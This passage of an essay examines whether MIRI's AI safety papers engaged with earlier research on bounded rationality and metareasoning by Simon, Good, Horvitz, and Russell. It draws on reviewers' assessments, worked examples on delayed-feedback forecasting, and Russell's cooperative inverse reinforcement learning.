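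Readers of the LessWrong forum may also have met the older ideas without their names. According to the forum's index page on bounded rationality, last edited in February 2025, the goal of the subject is to show why a limited agent's behavior is "in some sense the best a bounded agent can do", which is close to bounded optimality. Neither "bounded optimality" nor "metareasoning" appears in the page's definition or in the titles of the 30 posts it lists, though one post from 2009 is called "How Much Thought". This is only weak evidence of neglect, because the posts may discuss ideas that their titles don't mention.

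### Citations and what they do

Two papers from the newer group deal with much the same subject as the older work, one as a survey of open problems and one as a theory of choice. Their reference lists are very different:

| Older authors | Cited in *Embedded Agency* (2019)? | Cited by Oesterheld and colleagues (2023)? |
|---|---|---|
| Simon | No | No |
| Good | No | No |
| Horvitz | No | No |
| Russell and Wefald | No | Yes |
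| Russell and Subramanian | No | Yes, and compared with their own theory |
| Halpern and Pass | No | No |

*Embedded Agency* cites 63 works, about half of which have an author who worked at MIRI. Only six are older than Russell and Subramanian's 1995 paper, and they come from logic, economics, game theory and philosophy, not AI. Its only citation of Russell is a 2016 paper he co-wrote on how machines can learn people's goals.

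Demski and Garrabrant call their paper an informal survey, so it can leave a lot out, but one omission weakens their argument. They object to choosing an agent from outside its world, and they test this objection only against Orseau and Ring's designer, who has unlimited intelligence. The objection has less force against Russell and Subramanian's engineer.

Oesterheld and colleagues use the older theory to explain their own, which they contrast with bounded optimality. They skip most other work on bounded rationality because, they say, much of it concerns people, whose limits differ from a computer's. For example, most people find it hard to divide 1 by 17, which a computer does at once. This is a good reason to leave out Simon, but not Horvitz, who wrote about programs, or Halpern and Pass, whose agents also choose while computation is costly. The omission of Halpern and Pass is more surprising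 because Oesterheld and colleagues presented their paper at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), a conference series that Halpern helped start in 1986.

"Logical Induction" gives the older philosophers more credit. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem of logical uncertainty to a 1950 book by Good. They also credit him with early versions of two requirements for a good reasoner, that a program can compute the reasoner's probabilities and that these are roughly consistent before any proof arrives. They credit Gaifman with the requirement that beliefs become consistent in the end, and Savage with the idea that the probability of a remote digit should match the frequency of similar digits. Garrabrant and colleagues then prove that logical inductors have these properties.

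Good's 1950 book came out before he introduced type II rationality, so this credit is for his work on belief, not his work on the time and effort that thinking takes.

Critch and Krueger's 2020 report directs readers to chapters 1 and 3 of Russell and Wefald's *Do the Right Thing*. Chapter 3 contains the formula for the value of a computation. Recommending specific chapters helps readers more than a bare citation would, but it doesn't show that the report uses the theory.

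It is therefore fair to criticize *Embedded Agency* for not citing the older work, and partly fair to criticize Oesterheld and colleagues for this, but it would be unfair to criticize safety researchers as a group.

### What the reviewers said about earlier work

The reviewers judged the use of earlier work very differently in the three papers. They were most satisfied with *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. HOL is a logic used in proof-checking software. The paper is about a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. A version that can survive n rounds of updates approves one that can survive n − 1. Each extra round requires adding to the logic an assumption that another extremely large kind of set exists.

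The outside reviewer thought the paper built suitably on the most relevant earlier work, "especially since one of the authors was involved in some of that work". Experts already knew that a system needs layers like these to check its own proofs, and Bruno Barras had used the same kind of large sets. The reviewer thought Fallenstein and Kumar contributed the connection to self-updating software and the first working version in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately.

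The reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* who mentioned Russell and Horvitz left the question about prior work blank, but elsewhere wanted a comparison with 1960s research on how a learner can eventually identify a language from examples. The second outside reviewer thought the paper built on some earlier work but left out relevant research on proof complexity, which studies how long proofs must be.

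The third paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, received the most criticism. It deals with a forecaster who predicts the results of longer and longer computations, whose answers take increasingly long to arrive. The first outside reviewer listed nine earlier works on learning with delays, some of which the paper had cited and some of which it had missed. The reviewer considered the three researchers knowledgeable but corrected their description of one cited work. Its guarantee does not require a fixed limit on delays and still holds if they grow more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, it allows a delay of √t rounds, which is only 100 after 10,000 rounds. If the delay grows exponentially, a forecaster has seen only about seven answers after 1,000 rounds, and no method can keep up with the best adviser.

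The second outside reviewer of the same paper concluded instead that its setting was so new that there was little earlier work to build on. An adviser at the foundation found the proof complicated and couldn't tell whether the cause was "insufficient acquaintance with the relevant literature" or the unusual strength of the result.

The first reviewer also complained that the paper had overlooked the simplest standard method, which gives each adviser a weight that shrinks exponentially as its losses add up. Soares replied that this method fails on an example in the paper, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose the outcomes come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A fair coin is tossed once for each group, and every outcome in the group is 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The forecaster learns the result only when the group ends. One adviser always predicts 1, another always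 predicts 0, and a third always predicts ½. The loss is the squared error, so the third adviser loses ¼ every round.

Suppose the coin for the group of 1,000 lands heads. The adviser who always predicts 1 has then lost at most 111 points, while the one who predicts ½ has lost about 278. The standard method therefore puts nearly all its weight on the first adviser and predicts 1 for the next 10,000 rounds. If the next coin lands tails, the method loses a point each round. Averaged over heads and tails, it loses about ½ point per round in that group, twice as much as the adviser who predicts ½.

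The paper's algorithm avoids this by comparing advisers only on rounds far enough apart that each answer arrives before the next of those rounds begins. In this example it can use only about one round per group, and on those rounds the adviser who predicts ½ loses half as much as the others on average. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had therefore considered the standard method and had a reason to reject it, though they described some of the related work wrongly. Soares conceded that their notation was more unusual than necessary and wrote that "we aren't natives to this subfield".

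Expertise probably explains much of the difference. Kumar was a major contributor to HOL, and the paper he co-wrote used the right sources. Nobody on the paper about delays came from online learning. Conitzer, who had proved results about metareasoning in 2003, co-wrote the paper that compares itself with bounded optimality, though it doesn't cite those results. Three cases can't prove a rule, but they fit the idea that safety researchers used older work when one of them already knew it.

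### Whether anyone missed an answer

The clearest case of safety researchers missing an answer from older work is the question of when an agent should stop thinking or switch from a rough model to a slower, more accurate one. *Embedded Agency* raises this question without mentioning Russell and Wefald's formula, which largely answers it.

A citation would have saved readers some effort on this one subproblem, but Demski and Garrabrant would still have had to explain how an agent compares two models that describe the world in different terms. They also mention the problem only briefly and never claim to solve it, so the omission, though real, did little damage.

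The older work contained no full answer to logical uncertainty that later researchers could have missed. The reviewer who knew Russell's and Horvitz's line of work didn't point to any result in it that settled the question. Other reviewers suggested newer research in theoretical computer science. One recommended work on convex relaxations, which replace a hard problem with an easier one. Some of these methods produce numbers that no short calculation of a certain kind can distinguish from probabilities. This resembles the guarantee that no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor's prices, and a comparison would have been useful. An adviser listed several studies of how much accuracy a learner must give up to save time or memory, but was skeptical of one of the approaches.

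If MIRI missed something important here, it was therefore more likely in the computer science of its own time than in the work of the 1980s and 1990s. The first reviewer of the paper on delays made a related complaint: the question arises because computing power is limited, so it is "self-defeating" to answer it with an unlimited supply. The second outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* objected more narrowly that methods which go through every possible proof take exponential time. Soares replied that MIRI wanted to extend ideal Bayesian reasoning to the outputs of programs, and that existing ideal methods weren't even computable, so he counted a doubly exponential method as progress.

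### Russell in both groups

Russell belongs to both groups. In 2016, the year of his update on bounded optimality, he published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. This is the paper of his that Demski and Garrabrant cite. It describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot therefore has a reason to watch and learn before it acts.

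Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the person wants coffee and a 40% chance that she wants tea. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot makes coffee now, the expected value is 0.6. If it waits to see which tin she reaches for, it will know which drink to make, but the delay subtracts 0.1, so the expected value is 0.9. This calculation has the same form as Russell and Wefald's formula, except that the robot gains information by watching a person, while their program gained it by computing.

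This work addresses a weakness of bounded optimality, which assumes that the designer has stated the goal correctly. The game has no penalty for computation, so it doesn't combine the two theories. Russell knew the older theory better than almost anyone, and when he turned to safety he started with the goal rather than the limits on computation. This suggests that he didn't think bounded optimality already solved the main safety problems, though the evidence is weak because researchers change subjects for many reasons.

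Other AI researchers weren't using bounded optimality much either. The reviewer who named Russell and Horvitz described their topic as a hot one in cognitive science by 2016, and the foundation's advisers drew their own suggestions from elsewhere. One praised double Q-learning as an example of good research on reasoning systems. It corrects a standard method that estimates how good each action is, picks the action with the highest estimate, and uses that same estimate as the action's value. The optimizer's curse makes the result too optimistic. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates are typically off by about 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. Double Q-learning removes most of this error by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to judge it. It does not build on the work of Simon, Horvitz, or Russell and Subramanian. MIRI's failure to use the older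 theory was therefore typical of the field, though the complaint is fairer against MIRI than against most others because MIRI had made reasoning with limited resources one of its subjects.

Researchers in the older tradition may also have neglected MIRI's work. Simon died in 2001 and Good in 2009, so neither could have responded to MIRI's agenda. But Garrabrant and colleagues presented a short version of their work at TARK in 2017, where researchers who study reasoning about knowledge could easily find it. The reviewer who worked on decisions under computational constraints was enthusiastic about the general area but admitted to having looked at other MIRI papers "not very carefully".

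The timing of the reviews was also unlucky. Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delays was especially compelling by itself. The method in the first respects logical relations between sentences, and the method in the second learns how often similar sentences are true, but simple ways of doing each turned out to conflict. Resolving that conflict led to logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in September 2016, the month of Soares's reply. The reviewer had seen no reason to care about the particular property that *Inductive Coherence* guarantees. That objection is weaker against logical induction, because its single condition about betting implies many desirable properties. The reviewer's complaints about running time and about answers needed at short notice apply to logical induction too.
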